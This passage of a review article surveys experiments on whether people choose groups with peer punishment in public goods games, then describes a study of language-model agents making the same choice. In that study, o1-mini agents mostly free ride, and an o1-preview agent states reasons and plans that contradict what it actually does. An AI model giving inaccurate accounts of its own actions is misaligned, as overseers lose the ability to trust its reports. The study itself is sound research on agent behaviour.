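The SI's success could come from its rules, from the kind of people who join first, or from its gradual growth, which gives a small group time to agree on a standard before others arrive. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2009), in *Voting with Feet*, separated these explanations in an experiment with 264 people, again in groups of 12 for 30 rounds. They removed rewards, so people chose between a group with punishment and one without.

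About four of every 12 people who could choose joined the group with punishment in the first round, and 11 in the last. Of the 88 people in the punishment groups in the last round, 87 gave all 20 tokens and the other gave 19. So cooperation did not weaken at the end, contrary to standard theory.

For comparison, the experimenters assigned new participants to the two groups round by round, copying the moves that the first participants had chosen. The punishment groups had the same rules and grew at the same pace, but nobody had chosen to join them. Participants in these groups contributed an average of 11.0 tokens, compared with 18.7 under free choice. Contributions also varied much more between groups, with a standard deviation of about 6 tokens rather than 0.9.

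When people chose their group, 14 high contributors punished someone who had given less in the first round, compared with only one when the experimenters assigned people to groups.

Other participants stayed in fixed groups of six throughout. Their contributions did not differ significantly from those in the assigned groups that grew, so slow growth seems to matter little. In *On cooperation in open communities*, the published version of this research, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2014) conclude that free movement helps by producing the right initial match between people and institutions.

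This finding strengthens the case for free choice but weakens the case for sanctions alone. Being able to punish raised contributions even among people who were assigned to their group, since assigned members who could not punish gave only 3.9 tokens. But the near-perfect cooperation that makes the SI attractive appeared only when its first members had chosen to join it.

Newcomers also appear less willing to punish in the punishment-only experiment than in the 2006 one. About two thirds of them did not punish in the round in which they arrived. They had good reason not to, since the earnings of newcomers who contributed highly without punishing rose from 40.1 tokens to 49.1, while the earnings of those who contributed highly and punished fell from 40.4 to 35.4.

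However, most members eventually punished someone. Of the 92 who at some point shared the group with someone who gave less than they did, 81.5 percent punished such a person at least once, and more than half did so at least five times. Newcomers in the 2006 experiment mostly punished from the start. Both experiments ended in near-full cooperation, so second-order free riding by new arrivals need not ruin the institution as long as enough established members keep punishing.

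Free movement also depends on sanctions to sustain cooperation. Gürerk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Ehrhart and Keser (1999) in which people could move between groups but could not punish anyone. Free riders followed the high contributors from group to group, and contributions declined.

### Other settings and other prices

Lo Iacono and colleagues are cautious about how far their result extends. An exact replication has to keep the original token values, which they call rather arbitrary. They don't know how expensive sanctions could become before the SI lost its advantage, or whether a larger population would find cooperation easier or harder. Cost matters because if each token spent on punishment removed fewer than three from its target, early enforcers, who already start at a disadvantage, would have to spend more for the same deterrence.

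All seven labs are in Europe and recruited from their usual pools of volunteers rather than from the general public. The team had planned to include New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi, but the pandemic forced them to replace these labs with Bologna and Nuremberg. They warn against generalising the results to places with different cultural traditions.

Gürdal, Gürerk and Yahşi (2021), in *Culture and prevalence of sanctioning institutions*, had already compared Germany with Turkey. Turkey is a useful test because Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had found less cooperation there, and in some other countries, when participants could not choose whether their group had sanctions. Gürdal and colleagues let them choose. First choices and early contributions differed somewhat between the two countries, but participants in both clearly preferred the sanctioning institution in the end, and their contributions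 and sanctions developed in much the same way. The study extends the result to one more country, though it shares an author with the original.

### When people have more than two options

The last limit Lo Iacono and colleagues acknowledge is that participants had only two institutions to choose from. The SI's success shows that people came to prefer peer sanctions to no sanctions, but they had no chance to choose something better than either.

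Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, let people in Zurich choose among four institutions. One had no punishment, and another had ordinary peer punishment. In the main treatment, 128 people in groups of up to 12 played for 20 rounds.

In the third institution, each member first stated how much everyone should contribute. Members then saw the average of these non-binding requests before contributing and punishing as usual. The fourth institution also collected such requests, but its members elected one person each round to do all the punishing and shared the cost equally. In earlier work, Fehr and Schurtenberger had found that these requests had no effect on contributions when members could not punish each other.

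In the first round, 37 percent of participants chose the group without punishment, 36 percent chose peer punishment with requests, and nearly all the others chose the elected punisher. By round 2, about three quarters were in the two groups with requests, and this share later rose above 80 percent. Members of these groups gave about 90 percent of their tokens in the first round and soon gave nearly all of them. Those under an elected punisher immediately obtained about 80 percent of the possible gains from cooperation, so the costly early phase of the 2006 experiment almost disappeared.

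Hardly anyone ever joined the ordinary peer punishment group, although it had been the more popular of the two options in *Voting with Feet*. Participants could now choose a near copy with one extra feature, so this result does not show that people dislike peer punishment. When Fehr and Williams removed the requests in a further treatment, the group without punishment again emptied. About 70 percent of participants ended up under an elected punisher and about 30 percent in ordinary peer punishment, so most preferred to have someone else administer the sanctions.

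Fehr and Williams also assigned another 128 people to the same sequences of institutions that the first participants had chosen. In the two groups with requests, contributions and earnings were lower at first than under free choice, but the difference was gone after round 12. In *Voting with Feet*, by contrast, contributions in the assigned punishment groups never exceeded 60 percent of the endowment. A stated standard seems to have had some of the effect that self-selection had in the earlier experiment, but more slowly.

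Self-selection still helped at the beginning. People who had contributed more in five practice rounds without punishment were more likely to join the groups with sanctions. In 87 percent of cases, the first punisher these groups elected was the member who had contributed most in the practice rounds, compared with 50 percent in groups whose members the experimenters had assigned.

Elected punishers rarely punished the wrong people. They punished members who gave at least the average 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 8.1 percent under peer punishment. But they were also more lenient with members who gave less than the average, punishing them 65 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent under peer punishment.

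The election appears to have been important. Fehr and Williams contrast their result with an experiment by Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in which the experimenters appointed one participant as the permanent punisher. Many of these appointees punished people who had contributed more than average, and participants preferred ordinary peer punishment to having an appointed punisher.

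## The case that free choice leads away from enforcement: votes and evolutionary models

When people could move between groups, a minority paid to punish in the early rounds, and most of the others joined them once earnings had improved. The opposing view is that agents who can refuse enforcement will often do so before earnings improve. Punishing costs tokens immediately, while the benefit comes later and goes mostly to members who did not punish. An agent can therefore do well by leaving punishment to others, declining to fund an authority that punishes, or voting against any sanctions. If enough agents do this, the group never reaches the rounds in which sanctions would have raised earnings.

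Support for this view comes from experiments in which people vote on sanctions, and from evolutionary models in which players copy whoever earns more.

### People who used sanctions and then voted against them

Botelho, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Endogenous choice of institutional punishment mechanisms to promote social cooperation*, let 180 students at the University of Central Florida try both sets of rules before choosing between them. The students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in pairs that changed every round. Half of them played the rounds with punishment first. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the partner's earnings for that round. In most sessions, a contributed token returned 0.80 tokens to each member of the pair, as it would in a two-member institution with the multiplier of 1.6.

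The students then saw their own earnings under both sets of rules and voted on which to use for one final round, worth ten times as much as any earlier one. They voted in 13 cohorts of 6 to 26 people, and each majority's choice applied to its whole cohort.

Punishment had raised the average contribution from 5.5 to 7.4 tokens out of 20, but 78 percent of the students voted against it. Only one cohort had a majority in favour, and one was tied. In another cohort, all 26 members voted against it.

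Students who had earned more without punishment were 64 percentage points more likely to vote against it, whereas their partners' contributions had no detectable effect on the vote. Botelho and colleagues conclude that people judge an institution by the wealth it produces rather than by how well it reduces free riding.

This conclusion is compatible with the optimistic view, in which people also choose the rules that earn them more and end up under sanctions. But earnings don't explain all the votes. In four cohorts, average earnings were higher with punishment than without, yet only 23 of their 52 members voted for it. In the other nine cohorts, 17 of 128 did. (These counts are calculated from the published percentages.) Some of the remaining opposition may stem from the first round, when students who started with punishment used it heavily. The researchers suspect that some were finding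 out how it worked. In two cohorts, average earnings were roughly equal under both sets of rules but varied much more with punishment, which would have put off risk-averse students.

Botelho and colleagues also reexamined Fehr and Gächter's data. Participants in the reshuffled groups contributed more with punishment, but they earned 12.5 to 17 percent less over those ten periods than over the ten without it. If they had voted based on their earnings, they would probably have rejected punishment too.

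However, the Florida experiment's conditions were unfavorable to sanctions. In four cohorts, with more than half of the students, nobody met the same partner twice. Punishers in these cohorts could not gain from a partner's reform, because only that partner's later partners would benefit. The vote also covered only one round, which left no time to recover the cost of punishing.

The only cohort in which a majority voted for punishment had ten members, who were likely to meet again. They contributed about half of their tokens throughout the ten rounds with punishment and seldom had to use it. They earned an average of $1.26 a round with punishment and $1.05 afterwards without it. When they could punish again in the final round, contributions rose from almost nothing to more than 5 tokens.

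### What else is on the ballot

The students in Florida could choose only between no punishment and unrestricted punishment, in which anyone could punish anyone. Other experiments have let voters decide who could be punished. In an experiment by Ertan, Page and Putterman (2009), which Botelho and colleagues summarise, groups voted separately on whether to allow punishment of members who gave less than the average, the average, or more than the average. Across all votes, 61 percent of groups allowed punishment of below-average contributors only, and 35 percent allowed none. Noussair and Tan (2009) ran a similar experiment in which some members' contributions were worth more than others'. No group voted for unrestricted punishment, but 58 percent allowed members to punish those who gave less than average. Many voters who reject unrestricted punishment may therefore be objecting to the risk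 that free riders will punish contributors.

Sutter, Haigner and Kocher (2008), in *Choosing the carrot or the stick?*, a working paper published in a journal in 2010, had groups of four choose between punishment, rewards and neither before playing ten rounds together. Voting cost 10 tokens, and members could abstain. Those who voted repeated the ballot until they agreed unanimously on at least one option. In groups that chose punishment or rewards, a member could punish or reward each of the others once a round, for one token each time.

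In 40 of the groups, that token changed the other member's earnings by one token. Twenty-five of these groups ended up with neither kind of sanction, ten with rewards and five with punishment. One of those five got punishment by lot because nobody had voted. In another 20 groups, the token changed earnings by three. Seventeen chose rewards, three chose neither, and none chose punishment.

The preference for strong rewards is weak evidence of aversion to enforcement, because a reward that costs one token and delivers three makes the group richer whether or not it changes anyone's behaviour. When the experimenters imposed the rules, groups with strong rewards earned 29.4 tokens per member per round, compared with 24.8 under strong punishment and 23.9 with neither. In the sanctioning institution (SI) described earlier, a reward only moves a token from one member to another, so agents there don't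 have this reason to prefer rewards.

The votes on weak sanctions are harder to reconcile with the view that people simply choose the most profitable rules, because most groups picked the least profitable option. The five groups that chose weak punishment contributed 16.1 tokens on average and earned the most, while groups with weak rewards contributed 8.5 and groups with neither contributed 5.5. But weak punishment seems to have worked mainly in groups that wanted it, so the other groups might not have done as well with it. When the experimenters imposed it, groups contributed only 8.8 tokens, not significantly more than groups without sanctions.

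Abstention matters too, because 56 percent of the people offered weak sanctions did not vote. Afterwards, Sutter and colleagues asked the abstainers what they would do if the experiment continued. Forty-seven of them said they would now vote, and 27 of those favoured punishment, so a second ballot might have produced a different result.

Voters will also let an authority punish for them if the cost is low enough. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, let groups vote for formal sanctions under a central scheme, informal sanctions by members, or no sanctions. In the paper's 2011 version, most groups adopted formal sanctions when these were heavy enough to deter free riding and cost only a tenth of the surplus that cooperation could produce. Votes changed with the cost of formal sanctions, and groups chose informal ones "surprisingly often" and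 used them successfully. Markussen and colleagues also found that informal sanctions, and formal sanctions too light to deter free riding by themselves, worked more efficiently when a group had voted for them. The Florida result therefore should not be read as a general rule that voters reject peer punishment.

### Whether a worse dilemma creates demand for sanctions

*Conflict, cooperation, and institutional choice* (Jin, Columbus and colleagues, 2024) tested the expectation that people want sanctions most where self-interest makes cooperation hardest. Its two experiments, with 1,304 participants, varied how severely self-interest conflicted with the group's interest. Participants chose between no sanctions and one alternative, which was peer punishment for some, centralised punishment for others, and gossip combined with ostracism for the rest.

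A more severe conflict lowered contributions, and participants expected less of others and felt less obliged to contribute. But Jin and colleagues did not find that severity affected the choice to establish a sanctioning institution. This suggests that a greater need for enforcement is not enough to make people choose it, although a small effect could have gone undetected and the result does not mean that participants rejected sanctions.

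In Florida, students were 15 percentage points more likely to vote against punishment when the dilemma was more severe, the opposite of what one might expect. In the more severe version, each contributed token returned 0.60 tokens to each partner instead of 0.80. This made free riding more tempting, but it also reduced the benefit of ending it. Each contributed token gained the pair a net 0.2 tokens, compared with 0.6 at the higher return, so there was less gain to offset the cost of punishing.

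### Why voting and moving can give different answers

People who move between groups can watch both and correct a mistake in the next round. The Florida students had tried both sets of rules, but they voted once, after only ten rounds of each. The groups that Sutter and colleagues studied voted before they had tried anything. If such a group rejects sanctions, its members never find out what the sanctions would have done.

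A majority vote also binds everyone, so a minority that wants sanctions gets none. In the 2006 experiment, the 37 percent of participants who first joined the SI were enough to establish it, but they would have lost a majority vote among all participants. In the replication, most participants began under sanctions, so sanctions might well have won a vote.

The third difference is whether contributors can separate from free riders. After a vote, everyone stays in the same group, so enforcers face all its free riders at once, and contributors have nowhere else to go if sanctions lose. When people can move, contributors can leave free riders behind and start with fewer people to punish. Free riders who follow them cannot outvote the SI's members to remove sanctions, as they could if everyone had to follow the same rules.

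Cobo-Reyes, Katz and Meraglia ran an experiment in which people could both move between two groups and vote on whether to have sanctions. In a comparison version, the experimenters gave sanctions to only one group. Voting led to higher payoffs, less inequality and less migration, and over time participants tended to vote for sanctions. So voting does not necessarily lead away from enforcement when voters can also change groups.

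### How second-order free riders displace punishers

Each player in an evolutionary model follows a fixed strategy, such as always contributing and punishing, and doesn't vote or plan ahead. From time to time, a player compares its earnings with another's and is more likely to copy the other's strategy if the other earns more. Players also occasionally switch strategies at random. The models can therefore show whether a population of punishers would last if its members simply copied higher earners.

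The SI's payoff rules, given earlier, show where the difficulty lies. The earnings in the table below are calculated from those rules for a group of seven. Punishers contribute all 20 tokens and give each free rider two punishment tokens. Second-order free riders also contribute all 20 tokens but never punish.

| Punishers | Second-order free riders | Free riders | A punisher earns | A second-order free rider earns | A free rider earns |
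|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | – |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 45.4 | 47.4 | 37.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 45.4 | 47.4 | 43.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 45.4 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 45.4 | 47.4 | 61.4 |

Whenever there is a free rider, second-order free riders earn two tokens more than punishers, so players have a reason to stop punishing. While at least four punishers remain, the free rider earns less than everyone else and nobody wants to copy it. Once only three remain, the free rider earns the most, and free riding spreads.

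Punishers can also disappear while everyone is cooperating. They then earn exactly as much as second-order free riders, as the first row shows, so their numbers can rise or fall by chance. In simulations by Bodnar and Salathé (2012), in *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions*, peer punishers kept free riders out, but members who contributed without punishing drifted in until too few punishers were left and the free riders returned.

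The same problem is worse with pool punishment, because contributors who do not fund the authority earn more than those who do, even when there is nobody to punish. Theorists have proposed several solutions, but each works only under certain conditions.

### Letting players stay out of the game

One solution is to make the game optional. A player who stays out, called a loner, gets a small fixed payoff. This payoff has to be more than players get when everybody free rides, but less than contributors earn after paying for enforcement.

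If free riders have taken over, a player does better by staying out of the game. Once most players are out, a few contributors who start a game with each other do better than those who stay out, so others copy them. But free riders do better still among contributors, and the cycle begins again. Staying out thus lets a population escape universal free riding, but it doesn't protect the cooperation that follows.

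*Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014) models pool punishment when some players fund it and nobody fines those who don't. If players reliably copy higher earners, then in the long run loners (who stay out of the game), free riders and contributors who don't fund punishment each account for two sevenths of play, and players who do fund it account for one seventh. If nobody can stay out, everyone ends up free riding.

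The sanction-free institution (SFI) becomes an option of this kind only after its contributors have left, when everybody in it earns 40 tokens.

### Fining members who do not pay for enforcement

Fining both free riders and contributors who don't fund the pool can protect it. If the fine is larger than the payment to the pool, these contributors, known as second-order free riders, lose their advantage and cannot displace those who pay.

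These fines protect an existing authority but don't explain how one starts. Schoenmakers and colleagues state that if players cannot see in advance whether there is an authority, pool punishment emerges only if players are free to stay out, and lasts only if it also fines those who don't pay for it.

The authority also has to reach most of the people it is meant to govern. Bodnar and Salathé placed players on a grid where a game could include players too far away to punish. Pool punishment with fines for non-payers took over only when two members of the same game were likely enough to be within reach of each other. At intermediate reach, peer punishers did better because they pay only when they punish someone. At short reach, neither system worked. The transitions were abrupt, so a slight loss of reach could make the whole system collapse.

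Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2017), in *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations*, compared fines with exclusion, which denies free riders their share of the pot. Exclusion did better than fines whether or not players could stay out of the game. When second-order free riders, who refuse to fund sanctions, went unpunished, the most successful players were those who excluded free riders themselves, at their own expense. As with fines, players who funded a central authority to exclude people won only when second-order free riders were sanctioned too. When those free riders faced both exclusion and fines, the authority's funders took over the entire population.

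Groups can do without these extra penalties if players can see, before contributing, whether anyone has funded an authority. The model by Schoenmakers and colleagues includes opportunists, who never pay for the authority and contribute only if there is one. One paying member is enough to set up the authority for the whole group, and its fine is larger than the cost of contributing.

Let $G$ be what each member gains when everyone contributes, and $T$ the cost of funding the authority. A player who pays always earns $G - T$. An opportunist earns $G$ if at least one of the other $n-1$ members pays, and nothing otherwise. If a share $x$ of a large population are opportunists and the rest pay, the chance that none of the others pays is $x^{n-1}$. The two strategies earn the same when $T = x^{n-1}G$, which gives

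$$x = \left(\frac{T}{G}\right)^{1/(n-1)}$$

With groups of five, a gain of 2 and a cost of 0.7, opportunists make up 77 percent of the population. Fewer than a quarter of players pay for enforcement, yet about 73 percent of groups cooperate fully. Free riding doesn't destroy enforcement, because an opportunist in a group without a payer earns nothing. Unlike players in this model, SI members have no advance signal of punishment, because nobody there commits to punishing beforehand.

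### Charging a fee to enter

Another solution is to charge everyone who joins. *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation* (Sasaki, 2013) models a venture whose participants pay a fixed fee to a central authority before they decide whether to contribute. Second-order free riding is impossible among participants because they have all paid the fee. Players who stay out pay nothing and earn nothing.

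In a group of $n$ participants, the authority sets a total penalty of $n\delta$ and divides it among the free riders. If everybody free rides, each loses $\delta$, so the penalty deters them only if $\delta$ is larger than $c$, the cost of contributing. But a lone free rider bears the whole $n\delta$, so a $\delta$ just above $c/n$ is enough to deter it.

When everyone has to take part and $\delta$ lies between $c/n$ and $c$, a population moves to full cooperation if it starts with enough contributors and to full free riding if it starts with too few. Sasaki shows that if players can stay out, the population ends up cooperating in the long run wherever it starts. When free riding is widespread, players leave to avoid the fee and the penalty. Contributors can then re-enter and do well, because any free rider who joins them has few others to share the penalty with. In groups of five with a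 contribution worth 1, the option to stay out lowers the penalty needed to reach cooperation from any start from 1 to 0.2 per participant.

The fee must be smaller than the net gain from full cooperation, or nobody will enter. The system also needs an authority that collects the fee and punishes only free riders. Sasaki assumes this authority exists, so the model does not explain why self-interested players would create it. An agent that joins the SI pays no fee, so second-order free riding remains possible there.

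### When the early loss is recovered

Supporters of free choice can accept the payoff table and still doubt that a two-token disadvantage will drive punishers out. Punishers lose those tokens only when there is someone to punish. Late in the 2006 experiment, when free riders had become rare, high contributors who punished earned almost as much as those who did not. A difference that small matters a great deal in a model where players always copy the higher earner, but people may not notice it, or may keep punishing out of anger or custom.

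The objection to the votes is that they often came too early or covered too short a period. In the experiment by Ertan and colleagues, groups voted several times, and fewer of them prohibited punishment in later votes. In all seven labs where Lo Iacono and colleagues let people move freely for 30 rounds, the sanctioning institution (SI) overcame its early disadvantage in earnings.

In Valencia, SI members were behind in average earnings before round 10 and ahead afterwards. If participants had voted in round 10 based on their earnings so far, as most of the Florida students did, they would probably have abolished sanctions just before the sanctions began to pay off.

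## Which institution language-model agents choose

People mostly ended up under sanctions when they could move between groups, but often rejected sanctions when they voted. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested language-model agents that could move, with each agent choosing the sanctioning institution (SI) or the sanction-free institution (SFI) every round. Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B joined the SI almost every time, while those running on o1-mini joined it in 28 percent of their choices and mostly free rode in the SFI.

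### The runs and the prompt

Each run put seven copies of one model together for 15 rounds, producing 105 choices of institution. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most settings five times, for 525 choices each, but ran o1-preview and o3-mini-high only once because of the cost. An o1-preview run cost $55, compared with 28 cents for a Llama run. The seven agents in a run read the same history and react to each other, so five runs give closer to five independent observations than 525.

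The runs took place in early 2025 and used some older models, including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the September 2024 version of o1-mini. The results may not hold for later versions.

The prompt for choosing an institution lists the SFI as "Group A" and the SI as "Group B". After the rules and the history, it includes the instruction to "Reason deeply about the best strategy to follow moving forward". It doesn't define "best", so an agent could try to maximise its own tokens, the group's tokens or its rank. The printed prompts also omit the fact that the other players are copies of the same model. An agent given this information might reason that the others would probably decide as it did, which would be a reason to contribute.

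### What the agents chose

The table gives averages over all rounds, except for the human figures marked with an asterisk, which are for the end of the game only. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues took the human figures from the 2006 experiment.

| Players | Joined SI | Mean contribution (of 20) | Gave 15 or more | Gave 5 or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 92.9%* | 18.3 | 86.1%* | – | 1.66 |
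| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 92.2% | 0.0% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 76.6% | 0.0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 83.4% | 0.0% | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 24.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 47.6% | 9.2 | 43.8% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini-low | 42.9% | 9.3 | 0.0% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini-medium | 100.0% | 11.1 | 10.7% | 0.0% | 0.71 |
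| o3-mini-high (one run) | 70.5% | 12.6 | 65.7% | 29.5% | 0.88 |

Across the nine settings, models that joined the SI more often also tended to contribute more (the correlation is about 0.75, calculated from the averages above). Two settings don't fit this pattern well. GPT-4o-mini agents chose the SFI in four choices out of ten but never free rode, so they had little need of enforcement. The o3-mini-medium agents all joined the SI in every round but contributed only about half of their tokens on average.

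Agents with almost the same mean contribution can behave very differently. o1-preview and o3-mini-low contributed 9.2 and 9.3 tokens on average, but about 95 percent of o1-preview's contributions were either at most 5 tokens or at least 15, while 93 percent of o3-mini-low's fell between those limits.

In o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini-high, the share of high contributions is four or five percentage points below the share of SI choices, as expected if these agents usually contributed heavily in the SI and free rode in the SFI. The averages alone can't prove this, but it fits the stated reasons of o1-preview's agent, which planned to give 20 tokens in the SI and nothing in the SFI. If this pattern holds, the two-level dilemma is nearly a single decision for these models, because an agent that picks the SFI has already decided not to contribute. Most people in the 2006 experiment also changed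 their contributions in this direction when they switched institutions.

### Four patterns over time

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the models by how their contributions changed over the 15 rounds. The four traditional models fit the "increasingly cooperative" pattern, in which contributions start at a moderate level and rise. One Llama agent gave 10 tokens in round 1, 18 in round 3 and 20 in round 6. The researchers describe near-unanimous adoption of the SI as part of this pattern, but GPT-4o-mini is an exception.

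Only o1-mini is "increasingly defecting". Its agents leave the SI, contributions decline, and in the end nobody gives anything.

At its low and medium settings, o3-mini follows the "no change" pattern, in which agents pick a contribution, typically 10 tokens, and keep giving it. One o3-mini-medium agent gave 10 and joined the sanctioning institution (SI) in every round. In round 1 it reasoned that 10 was a compromise between its own interest and the group's. In rounds 7 and 15 it reasoned that everyone had been giving 10. The agents never punished or rewarded each other in the rounds quoted, because nobody had departed from the norm. They would all have earned more if everyone had given 20, but no agent tried it.

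The label fits o3-mini's institutional choices less well at the low setting. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that agents in this pattern either all adopt the SI or all reject it, but o3-mini-low's average of 43 percent means that either the runs differed from each other or the agents within them did.

Finally, o1-preview and o3-mini-high are "unstable", meaning their agents alternate between cooperating and free riding. The evidence for this pattern is thin because it comes from one run of each model.

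One o1-preview agent's stated reasons give some idea of how agents switch institutions. At first it preferred the SI because members who contributed everything and rewarded each other had earned the most. In round 4 it switched to the SFI, where free riders were reliably getting 40 tokens. By round 9 it was back in the SI, where it received 19 reward tokens and earned 66 in total. Later it returned to the SFI, then tried the SI again near the end, hoping to revive cooperation.

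The agent attributed its 66 tokens to mutual cooperation, but full cooperation pays only 52, and the other 14 came from other members. A full contributor who receives 19 reward tokens has at most 71 before giving any away, so this agent could have given away at most 5 (calculated from the payoff rules). Members who gave more rewards than they received would have found the SI less attractive than this agent did, which may help explain why cooperation there didn't last.

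### An agent that left after one round

One o1-mini agent started out willing to cooperate but ended up avoiding enforcement. In round 1 it joined the SI, writing that sanctions would let it encourage higher contributions and that the SFI carried a greater risk of free riding. It contributed 10 tokens to balance its own gain against the group's.

The other members punished this agent severely. It later reported a payoff of about −10.71 tokens for the round. Under the payoff rules, an SI member who contributes 10 in a group of seven has at least 32 tokens before sanctions, so sanctions must have reduced this agent's payoff by more than 40. It could have spent up to 20 of those tokens on sanctioning others, but it must still have received at least eight punishment tokens, when six would have been enough to deter a complete free rider.

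The agent was not a free rider by the study's definition, and in round 2 it noted that the others had also contributed around 10 tokens. So it apparently lost a large sum for doing roughly what everyone else did. An agent could learn from that experience that the SI is dangerous, but not that contributing more would make it safe.

In round 2 the agent moved to the SFI and gave nothing, reasoning that nothing there would make the others give more. In round 3 it compared its results from the two institutions and stayed. In round 6 it called round 1 its "sole experience" of the SI and stayed again. It was still free riding in round 10, although it observed that by then the others were giving little or nothing too.

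People also did poorly at first in the sanctioning institution (SI), but enough of them stayed for the others to see it succeed later. The o1-mini agents were all copies of the same model and had similar inclinations. If they all left the SI, none of them could see it succeed.

The agent's memory may have made it harder for the agent to return to the SI. The prompt included only five rounds of history, so from round 7 on it no longer showed round 1, the agent's own recent record from the SI. But the program also feeds an agent's stated reasons back to it. This agent mentioned its loss in rounds 3 and 6, so its conclusion could stay in the prompt after the record of round 1 was gone. The same feedback may help explain why o3-mini-medium repeated one contribution for 15 rounds.

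### What Llama agents wrote

Like o1-mini, the Llama agent first explained its choice of the SI by writing that the threat of sanctions could deter free riding and that rewards could encourage contributions. Their experiences then diverged. In round 5 the Llama agent observed that everyone had joined the SI and that contributions were rising. In round 13 it still regarded punishment as an important tool, while noting that nobody had used it. Its group gave rewards instead, and in the last round the agent proposed giving them to members who had received fewer.

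Llama agents also mention their own earnings. One explained a contribution of 20 tokens by saying that it would increase the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff", and might bring it rewards. The agent is wrong about the incentives, because in a group of seven, a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the agent who gives it. A Llama agent could profit from contributing only if this changed what the others did. In another passage, the agent assumes that the goal is to maximise payoffs, which the prompt never says.

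### The classified reasons

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the agents' written reasons into 15 categories, with some checking by hand. A reason could belong to more than one category. For the two patterns that differ most, the table shows what share of the reasons for choosing an institution fell into each selected category.

| Reason for choosing an institution | Rising cooperation | Rising defection |
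|---|---|---|
| Any economic reason | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Fostering cooperation | 83.1% | 28.7% |
| Gaining control over the game or other agents | 68.5% | 30.1% |
| Preferring a more certain outcome | 5.8% | 36.7% |
| Keeping the decision simple | 0.4% | 27.3% |
| Living off others' contributions | 2.9% | 20.4% |
| Avoiding punishment or retaliation | 6.1% | 7.4% |

Cooperative and defecting agents gave economic reasons equally often. The cooperative agents also talked about increasing their payoffs, but presented the sanctioning institution (SI) as a way to get everyone to contribute. Defecting agents were more likely to describe the sanction-free institution (SFI) as safe or simple.

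Fear of punishment appears surprisingly rarely among the defecting agents, given that one left after a heavy loss. The classifier may have counted such reasons as a preference for certainty, since comparing a negative payoff with a steady positive one could indicate either. The distinction matters because an agent that avoids the SI because its payoffs vary might return if they became steadier, while one that avoids punishment itself might not.

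The comparison is also limited because the defecting column covers only one model, o1-mini, and one of the cooperative players also did the classifying. For the two remaining patterns, many of the published percentages are of little use because they lack confidence intervals and exactly repeat a figure from another column.

Cooperative agents gave moral reasons for choosing an institution only 0.4 percent of the time, but 35 percent of their reasons for punishing or rewarding had a moral element. They justified joining the sanctioning institution (SI) by its expected results, and appealed to fairness mainly when deciding what individual members deserved.

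### Stated reasons and actual causes

An agent's written explanation of its choice may not reflect what caused the choice. In the last round, the o1-preview agent wrote that it would contribute 20 tokens and then gave 10. Two other statements attributed to it contradict each other. According to one, it rejoined the SI in round 8, but according to the other, it spent rounds 6 through 8 in the SFI and contributed nothing. Either the agent misdescribed its own history or the statements come from different agents.

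The robustness runs contain another clue. In the standard prompt, the agent gives its reasoning first and then its choice. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also wrote a version with a story about a community project, in which the answer format puts the choice first. A traditional model that follows this format has already committed itself to an institution before it writes any reason, and in round 1 it has no earlier reasons to read either. Llama agents still joined the SI every time. Their written reasoning may be a fair description of what influenced them, but they didn't need to write it down to make that choice. (A reasoning model such as o1-mini can reason before it produces the answer, so the order matters less.)

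### Agents and people compared

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that their best traditional models closely matched people's near-total migration to the SI. The end result is similar, but people in the 2006 experiment reached it more gradually. Only 37 percent of them began in the SI, and the rest moved there over many rounds. Llama agents chose the SFI only twice in 525 choices. Even if both came in the first round, 94 percent of the agents started in the SI. The same calculation gives a minimum of 77 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 63 percent for GPT-4o. In the seven replication labs, 53 to 69 percent of people started in the SI.

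Llama agents hardly migrated. They preferred the SI from the beginning and met nothing that changed this, so their success doesn't show that language models learn the value of sanctions from experience. The model whose agents clearly did respond to bad experience was o1-mini, and they moved away from the SI.

Models also punished less than people did, relative to how often they rewarded. People in the 2006 experiment gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while the nine model settings gave between 0 and 0.88. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt whether the models understand deterrence.

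A simpler explanation for Llama is that a group without free riders has almost nobody to punish. This explanation fits GPT-4o less well. Nearly half of its contributions were below 15 tokens, and people often punish members who give less than the rest, but GPT-4o agents gave no punishments, or so few that the ratio rounds to zero. The explanation also doesn't fit o1-preview, which had many free riders and gave about one punishment for every 12 rewards. However, its free riders may mostly have been in the SFI, where SI members could not punish them.

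A ratio also doesn't measure the amount of sanctioning. One punishment and one reward in a whole run give the same ratio as a hundred of each. On average, o1-mini agents gave more rewards than punishments, but one of them lost more than 40 tokens in round 1.

Design differences complicate all of these comparisons. The agents played in groups of seven instead of 12, which made the dilemma slightly easier, but they played only 15 rounds instead of 30. If a model population made up its early losses as slowly as people did in the Valencia replication, it would look like a failure after 15 rounds.

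The make-up of the groups probably matters more. In the 2006 experiment, a minority of early punishers set the standard for the rest. Seven copies of one model can't split into punishers and followers this way unless random variation or different histories make them behave differently. A single Llama agent among six o1-mini agents might sustain the sanctioning institution, or might become a free rider after enough bad rounds. Runs with mixed groups could test this, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not include any.

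### Changing the rules and the wording

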